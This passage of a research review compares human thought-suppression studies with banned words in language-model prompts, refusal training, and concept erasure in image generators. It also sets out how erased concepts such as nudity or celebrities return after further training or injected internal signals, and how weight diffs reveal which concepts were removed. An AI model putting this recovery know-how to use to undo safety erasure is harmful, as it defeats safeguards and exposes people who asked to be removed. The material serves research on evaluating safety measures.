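| | Thinking about the bear first | After suppression | After suppression with the Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16.4 | 22.1 | – |
| Second experiment | 15.5 | 34.1 | 21.0 |

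Having people think of a Volkswagen as their only distraction reduced the later surge in thoughts of a white bear, as Wegner and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that someone looking for a distraction turns to one object after another, such as the light switch or the table, and notes that each is not a white bear. Each object then becomes a weak reminder of the bear. A person with only one distraction forms fewer of these links. By the same reasoning, moving to a different room after suppression should also weaken the surge, because the reminders stay behind.

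Wegner and colleagues argued against another possible explanation, reactance, which is the wish to do whatever someone has forbidden. They reasoned that an order to think of a bear restricts a person's freedom as much as an order not to. If reactance were the cause, students who had just obeyed the order to think of the bear should have been especially keen to avoid it afterward, but they weren't.

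*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes a third explanation. People may notice that a thought keeps returning despite their efforts, conclude that they must want to think about it, and do so once they are free to. If so, the students with the most lapses during suppression should also have thought about the bear most afterward. The correlation was −0.10 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. These results don't support the explanation, but the groups of 17 students were too small to provide strong evidence against it.

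### An effortful search and an automatic monitor

Wegner later proposed a more general theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), in which controlling one's thoughts involves two processes. An operating process searches for something else to think about, which takes much more effort than the monitoring process that checks for signs of the unwanted thought. The monitor has to be sensitive to the thought to detect it, and this sensitivity keeps the thought close to awareness.

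The search usually provides enough distraction to outweigh the monitor. If the person is also memorizing a number or working under time pressure, the search weakens while the monitor continues. The theory therefore predicts that suppression will backfire immediately in people under mental load. It also predicts that the thought will surge after suppression ends, with or without load, because the search stops while the thought is still easily accessible.

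### Thirty-one studies combined

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 83 results from 31 studies to test both predictions. They expressed each result as

d = (average for suppressors − average for the comparison group) / standard deviation

so that a positive d means that the suppressors had the thought more often, or that it came to mind more readily. The comparison group had instructions to concentrate on the thought.

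| When researchers measured the thought | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without mental load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with mental load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.38 means the typical suppressor had the thought less often than about 92% of people who were concentrating on it. A d of 0.19 means the typical former suppressor had it more often than about 58% of the comparison group.

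The later surge is therefore small, and it may not exist. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, which inflates the average of published results. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this bias, the surge was no longer statistically significant, though they caution that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Niczyporuk adds that 46% of the results in their analysis were in the opposite direction, with fewer thoughts after suppression. Few of the studies followed people for more than ten minutes, so even a real surge might be short-lived.

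The immediate effect under load remained after the correction, but only a handful of studies measured it. Most used indirect measures, such as how much a word related to the thought slowed people down in another task. The only one that used people's own reports did not find the effect. People may underreport a thought they are supposed to suppress, but a word can also be easy to bring to mind without people dwelling on it. Similarly, finding a concept in a model with a probe does not show that the model will act on it.

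### Why the comparison group matters

Wang and colleagues left out studies that compared suppressors with people who were free to think about anything. They argued that suppressing a thought and concentrating on it both take effort and can both fail, whereas someone with no goal has nothing to fail at. Comparing suppression with concentration suits a test of Wegner's theory, but it does not show whether people would be better off not trying to suppress a thought.

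The result without load may overstate how well suppression works, because almost anyone will think of a bear less often than people who are trying to think of one. The result under load may understate it, because a difficult second task interrupts concentration as well as suppression, so part of the 0.34 could come from concentrators losing the thought. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which load had both effects.

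The later surge is also open to question because, in many of these studies, the comparison group concentrated on the thought in both periods. They may have grown tired of it by the second, which would make the former suppressors look preoccupied by comparison. Wegner's experiments avoided this by swapping the order of the tasks, but then one group thought about the bear in the first five minutes and the other in the second five.

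Under this report's definition of rebound, the right comparison group would be people who spent the first period on something unrelated and then received the same invitation to think about the bear. Comparing them with the people who suppressed the thought would show whether suppression made it easier to elicit than leaving it alone.

### Suppressing a memory

Think/no-think experiments also have a baseline of this kind. People first learn several dozen pairs of words. The researchers then show them the first word of some pairs and ask them either to recall the second word or to keep it out of mind. The remaining pairs, which are the baseline, don't appear at this stage. In a surprise test at the end, people recall a smaller share of the words they suppressed than of the words from the baseline pairs.

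The effect is small, at about 0.28 standard deviations, but opposite to the white bear results. It grows when people suppress a word more times, and it persists when researchers pay them for each correct answer. It also appears, less reliably, when the test uses a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter R for "roach". If people struggle to recall the word even from a new cue, suppression has probably made the memory itself harder to reach, rather than only weakening its link to the other word in the pair.

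Brain scans fit this account. During suppression, activity rises in the prefrontal cortex and falls below its resting level in the hippocampus, which helps retrieve memories. The size of these changes predicts how much people forget.

Several laboratories have failed to find the forgetting effect in healthy people. A meta-analysis also found no significant effect in people with mental disorders or symptoms of them. Niczyporuk nevertheless considers the think/no-think evidence stronger, because a smaller share of the experiments fail and there are fewer signs of publication bias. The review concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the paradoxical effects. A registered replication across several sites, still under way when the review appeared in December 2025, should give a better estimate than the existing studies.

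This reading is reasonable, but the contrast is less sharp than it seems. An effect of 0.28 is not much larger than the 0.19 reported for the white bear surge, and the main difference is how consistently researchers find each effect. The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Someone could forget a word from a list after suppressing it for a few seconds at a time and still find it hard to keep a single thought out of mind for five minutes.

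One difference especially relevant to language models is that white bear instructions name the thing to avoid, while a think/no-think trial shows only the cue. The psychologists Anderson and Huddleston argue that naming the target makes suppression inherently difficult, because people have to remember what they are avoiding. Niczyporuk agrees that not naming the target may help but points out that people can suppress thoughts that the instructions name. In daily life, people also usually know which thought they want to avoid.

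The belief that suppression is harmful comes largely from questionnaires rather than experiments. People who score high on the White Bear Suppression Inventory report more depression, anxiety and obsessive symptoms. But many of its items measure whether unwanted thoughts occur, and only some measure whether a person tries to suppress them. When researchers score the two kinds separately, the symptoms correlate mainly with the items about unwanted thoughts. People with more unwanted thoughts also have more reason to suppress them, so a correlation between suppression and unwanted thoughts would not show that suppression caused the thoughts.

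### Forbidding a word and mentioning it

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes a similar paradox in language models, in which naming a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even if the prompt says not to. Mann, Saxena and colleagues tested this in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) using ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts. Each prompt introduces a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and forbids a related word, such as "Eiffel". After up to 1,024 tokens of filler, the researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be the forbidden one.

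The filler was meant to act as mental load. Some of it continued the topic, some was grammatical but nearly empty of meaning, and some repeated the surrounding text. The main measure was

Δ = log₂ P(word | this much filler) − average log₂ P(word | the longest filler)

where each unit, or bit, stands for a doubling of the probability. Mann and colleagues counted a positive Δ as rebound.

Mann and colleagues tested nine models with openly available weights, from GPT-2 Small to models with about 20 billion parameters. Eight showed clear rebound by this measure. In the ninth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rebound was slight or negative. They suggest that the heavier use of synthetic data in its training may be the reason, but they did not test this. They conclude that filler about the topic produces the strongest rebound, but when they summed rebound across all filler lengths, this was true in only five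 of the nine models.

The comparison with mental load is also loose. Load makes people's ongoing attempts at suppression fail, but in the eight models with clear rebound, the forbidden word was most likely soon after the prompt mentioned it, and the effect faded as more filler text came in between. Δ fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths.

A simple mention could produce the same pattern, since writers often repeat a word they have just used. Mann and colleagues compared each ban with the same ban followed by the longest filler, so both sides of the comparison contained the ban and the word. They also had a neutral condition without the ban, but removing the ban removed the word too. Neither comparison isolates the effect of forbidding the word. For that, the researchers would also need a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. The effect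 of adding a ban would then split into two parts:

log₂ P(ban) − log₂ P(no mention) = [log₂ P(mention) − log₂ P(no mention)] + [log₂ P(ban) − log₂ P(mention)]

The first bracket is the effect of naming the word, and the second is the effect of forbidding it. The invented numbers below show how the two can differ.

| Prompt | Probability of the word | log₂ P |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 1 in 16,384 | −14 |
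| Mention without a ban | 1 in 64 | −6 |
| Ban | 1 in 512 | −9 |
| Ban, then long filler | 1 in 8,192 | −13 |

The rebound here would be 4 bits on ReboundBench's main measure (−9 + 13) and 5 bits compared with the neutral prompt (−9 + 14). But naming the word added 8 bits and the ban subtracted 3, so the word was eight times less likely when forbidden than when mentioned without a ban.

The neutral prompt is still the right baseline for a developer deciding whether to add a ban, because leaving out the ban also leaves out the word. For the same reason, comparing against it can't show that prohibition itself backfires, as it is supposed to in people.

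Mann and colleagues also disabled more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, about 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Most of the rebound came from 15 to 20 heads, mainly in the middle layers. These heads resemble the "Waluigi components" in the earlier experiment on Llama-2. But a head that copies recent words would also make a word more likely after an ordinary mention, so testing these heads without a ban would show whether their effect depends on the prohibition.

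### The same question with and without a ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, first normally and then with an instruction not to use the expected answer, such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". As in ReboundBench's neutral condition, the prompt without the ban didn't mention the word, so the comparison tests the combined effect of naming a word and forbidding it.

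The result depended on how likely the model was to say the word without the ban. On questions where it would have given the expected answer at least 80% of the time, it broke the ban in 44% of its replies. Even so, Rana's figures imply that the ban lowered the word's probability on these questions by an average of about 56 percentage points.

On 1,004 questions, the model would have given the expected answer less than 20% of the time without the ban. Under the ban, it gave that answer in only 5% of its replies, but the word's average probability barely changed, rising by about a percentage point or less. On 942 of these questions, the model's most likely answer under the ban avoided the word, and the word's probability fell by about 2 points. On the other 62, the model gave the forbidden answer, and the word's probability rose by an average of 41 points.

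This increase is the closest thing to rebound in these experiments, but it has an ordinary explanation. The forbidden word was always the expected answer, so a model that would have missed the answer could find it in the instruction. Banning an irrelevant word would give no such hint, and it would be worth testing whether the increase then disappears.

Across all the questions, the ban made the word more likely in about 16% of cases. The rate was 27% when the model broke the ban and 13% when it obeyed. Part of that difference comes from how the cases were grouped, because a model breaks the ban only when the forbidden word ends up with a high probability. Rana concludes that most failures occur because the ban doesn't lower the word's probability enough, not because it raises it.

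The model's attention didn't explain why it broke the ban either. It paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper had not reported how often such patterns occurred in successes.

The difference between success and failure appeared in the last few of the model's 28 layers. Rana took 250 of the questions and replaced the activity in one layer at a time with that from the same question without the ban. This raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 38 points when the model had obeyed the ban. When the model had broken it, the change lowered the probability by up to 15 points, so the ban had made the word more likely in at least some of these cases. Rana deliberately included many questions to which the word was an unlikely answer, where that kind of failure is most common.

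### Forbidden concepts inside the model

The white bear study by Ramnauth and Scassellati, which found that forbidden concepts stayed readable inside language models, used a more complete set of comparisons. It covered 17 concepts with 136 short writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, and gave the model each task in five versions. One version added no instruction. The others asked the model to include the concept, forbade it by name, forbade it by describing it instead of naming it, or forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

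Probe scores were nearly as high for a forbidden concept as for a requested one. In most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was between 0.82 and 0.86 when the prompt forbade the concept, between 0.87 and 0.90 when it requested the concept, and below 0.3 when it contained neither instruction. But these scores come from the positions in the prompt that refer to the concept, and it isn't surprising that a model represents a white bear while reading the words "white bear", whatever the instruction.

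A probe at the last token gave a different result in one early layer, where the forbidden concept scored 0.67 and the requested one 0.37. Word order may explain this result, which looks like the strong form of the white bear effect. Early layers tend to reflect nearby words, and in the researchers' example the ban ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description". In later layers, the requested concept was more readable than the forbidden one.

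Ramnauth and Scassellati checked whether the probe was just detecting the concept's name by using the version in which the forbidden item was a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They averaged the activity over the whole text and repeated the test on three models.

| Model | Concept absent | Description forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
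| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The probe therefore detects more than the name. But the description still refers to a white bear, and a model has to represent the animal to understand the description. None of the five versions described the concept without forbidding it, so the test can't show whether forbidding the concept has any effect beyond that of mentioning it.

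Average attention to the forbidden concept did not rise, although the researchers had expected it to. About 1.0% of the model's attention went to the concept's words when the prompt forbade it, compared with 1.2% when the prompt requested it. Some individual heads attended to the concept more when it was forbidden, including one in layer 14 that gave it nearly 7 percentage points more of its attention. These heads might be detecting the forbidden word, like Wegner's monitor, but Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test this by disabling them.

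The models' writing also showed no rebound. They mentioned the concept in 10% of replies with no extra instruction and in 48% with the request. The paper reports that the ban reduced the rate to zero, but its analysis of suppression excluded replies that broke the ban, and the zero covers 375 of 408 replies. Even if all 33 missing replies mentioned the concept, the rate would be 8%, still slightly below the 10% without extra instruction.

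Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for subtler traces, such as a kitchen scene that describes chopping at length but never mentions knives. Replies written under the ban scored 0.012 higher on similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies written without any instruction, about a tenth of the effect of requesting the concept. A ban on something unrelated moved replies even closer to the concept than a ban on the concept itself did. The shift may therefore come from adding any prohibition to the prompt, so it is weak evidence that the forbidden concept leaked into the text.

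### From instructions to training

Banning a word in a prompt is somewhat like the instruction in Wegner's experiments, because both mention the thing to be avoided. The banned word stays in the text the model reads as it generates each token, and the model needs some representation of the word to avoid it. This could make some failures more likely, especially when the model would not have produced the word if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

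Refusal training changes a model's weights, so the prompt doesn't have to remind the model which subjects are forbidden. The model still has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it selectively, but the user's request brings up the subject. The model doesn't have to keep searching for the forbidden subject while it writes about something else, so the monitor in Wegner's theory gives no reason to expect refusal training to cause rebound.

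Mental load has no obvious counterpart in language models either. In people, a second task draws on the same limited effort as the search for distractions. A standard language model runs every token through the same layers, whether or not the surrounding text is distracting. A long or complicated prompt can make a model fail to apply the ban, but a monitor left running by itself is not needed to explain that failure.

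Wegner's earlier explanation, in which distractions turn into reminders, fits training better because it involves learning new associations. Refusals that keep naming what they decline might create faint associations, as the repeated denials about Brennan Holloway did. A model trained to offer an alternative would be less likely to learn them, much as thinking of a red Volkswagen reduced the later surge in people. Rana similarly suggests replacing "do not say Paris" with an instruction to use only general geographic terms, but did not test whether this works better.

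Think/no-think experiments are closer to refusal training than the white bear experiments are. A person repeatedly sees a cue and withholds the response, much as a model in refusal training repeatedly sees a request and learns to produce something else. In people, this practice makes the withheld word slightly harder to recall. The final test gives a person one chance to recall each word and doesn't measure how quickly they could relearn it, so it can't show that the memory is gone. A person could fail to recall a word and still relearn it much faster than they first learned it, as many language models do with unlearned knowledge.

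## Negative prompts and erased concepts in image generators

Many image generators accept a negative prompt, which is text describing what to leave out of a picture. Like a chatbot prompt that bans a word, a negative prompt names the unwanted thing. But the generator applies it by subtraction while making the image, so the method doesn't depend on the generator following a prohibition. A developer who wants to remove something for every user can instead use concept erasure, which changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws that thing. One of the best-known erasure methods trains the same subtraction into the weights.

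### How a generator subtracts

Most of these generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned images, and the model learns to estimate the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, at each of a few dozen steps, estimates the noise and removes some of it. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

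A model that simply used its estimate for the user's prompt would follow the prompt loosely. Generators therefore make a second estimate with no text and exaggerate the difference between the two, a technique called classifier-free guidance. A negative prompt takes the place of the missing text:

Combined estimate = (1 + w) × E₊ − w × E₋

E₊ is the estimate for the user's prompt, E₋ is the estimate for the negative prompt, and w sets the strength of the guidance.

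Suppose a user asks for a portrait of a woman and enters "glasses" as a negative prompt. Each estimate contains thousands of numbers, but we can follow a single direction, in which a positive value moves the picture toward glasses and a negative value moves it away. In the table, w is 6.5, and the other numbers are invented. Without a negative prompt, we take E₋ to be zero in this direction.

| Situation | E₊ | E₋ | Combined |
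|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses are forming, no negative prompt | 0.8 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Glasses are forming, negative prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No glasses are forming, negative prompt | 0.2 | 0.8 | −3.7 |

When glasses are already taking shape, both estimates point toward them and nearly cancel, so a push of 6.0 shrinks to 0.8. When the picture shows no sign of glasses, the subtraction has little to cancel, and the result overshoots to −3.7. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety systems that subtract a description of harmful content. Weak guidance fails to cancel the content, while strong guidance also removes harmless features and makes the picture worse.

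### Glasses that appear after a negative prompt

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of when and how this subtraction works. The study used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps per image and tracked which part of the picture the model linked to each word. The model linked "glasses" to a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth step when it was the negative prompt. The delay makes sense because the model computes the two estimates separately and can't link the negative prompt to a face until the ordinary prompt has produced one.

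The researchers measured the strength of a negative word by dividing the model's attention to that word by its attention to the most relevant word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman". For nouns, this ratio peaked around the fifth step and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives, such as "rusty" in a picture of a coin, it leveled off around the tenth step. These figures come from 10 pairs of prompts with 10 random starting points each.

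Whether a negative prompt succeeded also seemed to depend on timing. In one successful example, the model linked "potted plant" to the right place between the fourth and seventh steps, early enough to cancel the plant. In a failed example, it didn't make the link until the eighth step, when the plant was nearly complete.

A negative prompt used too early could add the thing it was meant to keep out, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. In one of their two pictured examples, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but it drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. When the researchers left the negative prompt in place for longer, the glasses did not appear.

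Their explanation starts with the overshoot, in which subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a blank area leaves a glasses-shaped mark, much as adding one would. The mark resembles the beginnings of a pair of glasses, so the estimate for the ordinary prompt begins to shift toward completing them. The negative prompt counteracts this tendency while it is active, but the tendency persists in the steps after the negative prompt is removed.

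In the invented example, suppose the overshoot raises E₊ from 0.2 to 0.6. With the negative prompt in place, the combined estimate is 7.5 × 0.6 − 6.5 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the picture still moves away from glasses. If the user then removes the negative prompt, the estimate rises to 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.5. It would have been 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 if the user had never used a negative prompt, so the brief suppression has tripled the push toward glasses.

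Ban and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation on five pairs of prompts and found that the negative prompt did shift the ordinary estimate further toward the unwanted object. For the second part, they showed that consecutive estimates were almost identical during the first 25 steps, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%. This is weaker support than it seems, because most of each estimate describes the noise left in the picture, which changes little between steps whatever the prompt.

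Reverse activation is rebound in the strict sense, since the same prompt and starting noise produced glasses after suppression and none without it. It also resembles the surge of white bear thoughts that Wegner reported after people stopped suppressing them, although nothing in the explanation corresponds to a mental monitor. But two pictures are too few to show how often it happens. Any change to the early steps alters the final image, and some altered portraits will include glasses by chance. A fair test would also use an unrelated negative prompt, such as "umbrella", for the same three steps and compare how many portraits gained glasses with each prompt.

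Ordinary use of negative prompts doesn't create the conditions for reverse activation, because the negative prompt normally stays in place until the picture is finished. In a much larger test, with 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, negative prompts applied throughout removed the named object in more than half of cases. Applying them only from step 5 to step 15 removed the object about 85% as often and usually left the rest of the picture closer to the original.

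### Newer generators

Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) show in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* that the same formula for negative prompts applies to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model, even though it estimates a direction from noise toward an image instead of the noise itself. They used negative prompts to make pictures more original. At each step, a second model identified what was in the unfinished picture, such as "cat" in a picture of a new kind of pet, and the system added that word to the negative prompt.

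This worked better than giving the generator the full list from the start. The result fits the finding that a negative prompt has most of its effect once the unwanted thing has begun to appear. Golan and colleagues measured how novel and recognizable the pictures were, but not whether an early negative prompt could produce the thing it named.

Users can also put the prohibition in the ordinary prompt, but this works badly. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, gave two newer generators prompts with phrases such as "without a pink elephant". FLUX still tended to draw the unwanted things, and so did Stable Diffusion XL, even when it was also given a negative prompt. In one example, a request for a plate of food with a pink elephant missing produced a prominent pink elephant.

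A user who wants a picture without an elephant would do better not to mention one. But as with banned words in language models, the elephant may appear because the prompt mentions it rather than because the prompt prohibits it. The two generators also made each picture in only four steps, so a negative prompt whose effect peaks at the fifth of 30 steps has no obvious counterpart in them.

### Training the subtraction into the weights

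A negative prompt protects only the picture to which someone applies it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out, so developers looked for ways to change the model itself. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), called Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, starts from a formal goal. The erased model should draw an image x with probability

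P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where P(x) is the original model's probability of drawing x, P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the unwanted concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the less likely the new model should be to draw it.

In terms of noise estimates, this goal becomes another subtraction. A frozen copy of the original model supplies two estimates, E(c) for the name of the concept and E(∅) for no text, and training moves the new model's estimate for the concept toward

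Target = E(∅) − η × [E(c) − E(∅)]

If η is 1, E(∅) is zero and E(c) is 0.8 in the direction of glasses, the target is −0.8. So the new model learns to move away from glasses when given a prompt for them. The training needs no pictures of glasses, because the target is computed from the original model's predictions.

That efficiency is also a reason to doubt that the knowledge disappears. Like the objectives for language-model unlearning, this objective is defined by what the model should produce, so a model that still encodes glasses can satisfy it by reversing the direction that represents them.

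The method worked well with ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, each from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested whether a classifier could recognize the objects in new pictures. Average recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the other objects. For churches, it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, partly because the model removed the crosses but kept the buildings.

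Erasure also suppressed artists' styles better than negative prompts did. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as a set of real works. The average rating was 3.21 for Stable Diffusion's imitations, 2.22 when the artist's name was used as a negative prompt, and 1.12 after erasure.

In another comparison, using 4,703 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the erased version produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data, produced 417. The filter evidently missed many explicit images, so the comparison doesn't show how well clean data would work.

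Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. With the erasure strength η at 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity and reduced recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. With η at 10, it removed 92% of the nudity but reduced recognition by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence.

The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. Some of the weights in Stable Diffusion connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. A version called ESD-x changes only these weights, which removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and mostly spares other artists. A version called ESD-u changes the remaining weights, which also removes aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-u is therefore less suitable for erasing a single artist's style but better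 for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

Some later methods leave the network that draws the image unchanged, so it can still draw the erased concept. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, changed only the first layer of the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. They trained it so that the encoder's final output for the unwanted concept moved toward a random direction or a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The edited encoder also worked in Flux without further training.

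### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Gandikota and colleagues described their method as permanent and safe even for models whose weights anyone can download. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, 2025) tested that claim on seven erasure methods, including both versions of ESD. They distinguish avoidance, in which the model is guided away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any guidance.

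The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept in pictures from five of the methods, averaged over ten objects and three artistic styles. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly calculates a change to the weights that connect words to pictures. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The last column covers concepts the method was supposed to leave alone.

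| Method | Ordinary prompt | Recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful when tested with ordinary prompts, but their results differ in the recovery test. The two that resisted recovery best also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. General damage can't explain all of their resistance, though. If gradient ascent had weakened the erased concepts only as much as the unrelated ones, its recovery score would have been closer to 50% than to the actual 0.6%.

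How well a method keeps a concept erased may depend on the test. STEREO, which was designed to withstand attacks, scored 6.3% in the recovery test but 21.2% in another test that gave the model some visual context. Even the worst-performing method scored 62.1% in that second test, below the original model's 78.0%, so the erased models showed no rebound.

As Lu and colleagues strengthened gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the model tended to settle on a single, similar replacement for the erased concept. The two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws with no prompt. This difference fits the distinction between destroying a concept and avoiding it, but the researchers caution that avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement.

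The study has no clean comparison model, which matters most for the methods with middling scores.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

If a company erases a concept from a model and later trains the model on new material, that training alone can undo the erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate experiment, they removed automobiles, ships and birds and trained on other objects. The table shows how often the erased people or things were recognizable when the model was asked for pictures of them. EraseDiff and MACE are other erasure methods.

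| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that some methods only hide a concept. Celebrities' faces are like the independent facts that Deeb and Roger used. One face gives no information about another, so the new pictures could not have taught the model the faces it had lost.

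These results are not evidence of rebound. The same detector recognizes more than 99% of the celebrities in pictures from the original model, so an erased model could hardly score higher. Suriyakumar and colleagues also don't report giving the original model the same further training.

UCE was among the easiest methods to undo in Lu and colleagues' recovery test, yet further training hardly affected it. Both results make sense if UCE redirects a name but leaves intact the model's ability to draw what it refers to. For example, UCE might make the model treat a celebrity's name as "a person". Training on other celebrities doesn't require changing that redirection, but an input that doesn't depend on the name can get around it. How easily an erased concept returns therefore depends on the method used to elicit it.

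Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from a simplified linear model that an erased concept starts to come back whenever the changes made by further training overlap even slightly with the directions that erasure removed. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in language models, where retraining on one text revived another, forgotten text when the two pulled the weights in similar directions. It is an open question whether the mathematical result holds for full-sized generators, which are not linear.

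Sometimes an erased concept came back when the model was asked for something else. In one example, the researchers removed five kinds of object, including automobiles, and kept airplanes. After further training, the model drew an automobile when asked for an airplane. Four of the seven erasure methods they tested had this problem in at least one experiment.

This looks more like rebound than the celebrities' return does, because an intact model would rarely draw a car when asked for an airplane. But the erasure had already made the model worse at drawing airplanes (one had a wing lying on the ground), so it may have confused one vehicle with another. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give the original model the same further training and count how often the erased model drew other wrong objects, such as trains, that nobody had tried to remove.

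### What remains inside an erased model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for erased concepts inside the model. They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gave 67 usable combinations. Without changing the erased model's weights or prompts, they gave it internal signals derived from the original model and compared the results with those from random signals of the same kind.

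According to an automatic detector, the concept returned in 40 of the 67 cases. These were 26 of the 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The total of 40 is somewhat generous because it includes every case in which either of two versions of the test succeeded. Separately, the versions succeeded in 22 and 37 cases.

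Tests on new pictures gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the original experiment had restored the cat in 76% of pictures. A new experiment with settings fixed in advance restored it in 7 of 48, compared with none for random signals. A trial with one breed of dog on a version of FLUX restored the breed in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random signals, a difference that could easily be chance. The detector also counted some pictures that had cat fur but no cat. When people judged a sample of the cat pictures, they found a recognizable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for random signals.

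In two erased models, the concept seemed to come back stronger than before. After the intervention, a detector found the style of the painter Georges Seurat in 94% and 91% of their pictures, compared with 84% of the original model's. The original model did not receive the intervention's extra signal, so the increase isn't rebound. The detector may also have been responding to pointillism, the technique of painting in dots, rather than to Seurat's style in particular.

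A more basic uncertainty in every case is whether the erased model had kept the concept and the signals merely triggered it, or whether the signals supplied much of what was missing. The signals carry information about the concept, and they could sometimes make a model draw it even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much information survives erasure. Giving the same signals to a model that had never learned the concept would help to settle the question.

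### Edits that reveal their target

Even a successful erasure may reveal what the developer wanted to hide. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compared models' weights before and after erasure. They could tell which concepts the developer had erased, and how many, from the changes alone, without generating any images.

The researchers tested three image generators and two video generators, erasing up to 20 concepts from a single model. They counted a result as correct only if it listed every erased concept and no others. For objects, at least 90% of results were correct in every setting they reported, and most settings reached 100%.

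Comparing pictures from the two models worked much less well, because erasing one concept also changes how a model draws others. Even when the number of erased concepts (five) was known, this approach identified only 16% to 52% of them, depending on the erasure method.

Editing a model to erase a concept thus leaves a trace that people can use to identify the concept. The trace doesn't make the concept easier to draw, so it isn't evidence that suppression strengthens what it suppresses. If an erased model draws a certain face in 1% of pictures, it will still do so at the same rate after someone works out whose face the developer removed. Deng and colleagues identified the erased concepts but didn't test whether they were easier to bring back.

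The mark does help someone who wants to recover an erased concept but doesn't know which one to look for. The benefit is limited because reading the mark requires the original model, which can already draw everything the developer erased. However, the original model alone doesn't show which concepts the developer chose to erase. If a company removes a few private individuals from its generator at their request, the original model may be able to draw thousands of people, but only the edit shows which of them asked to be removed.
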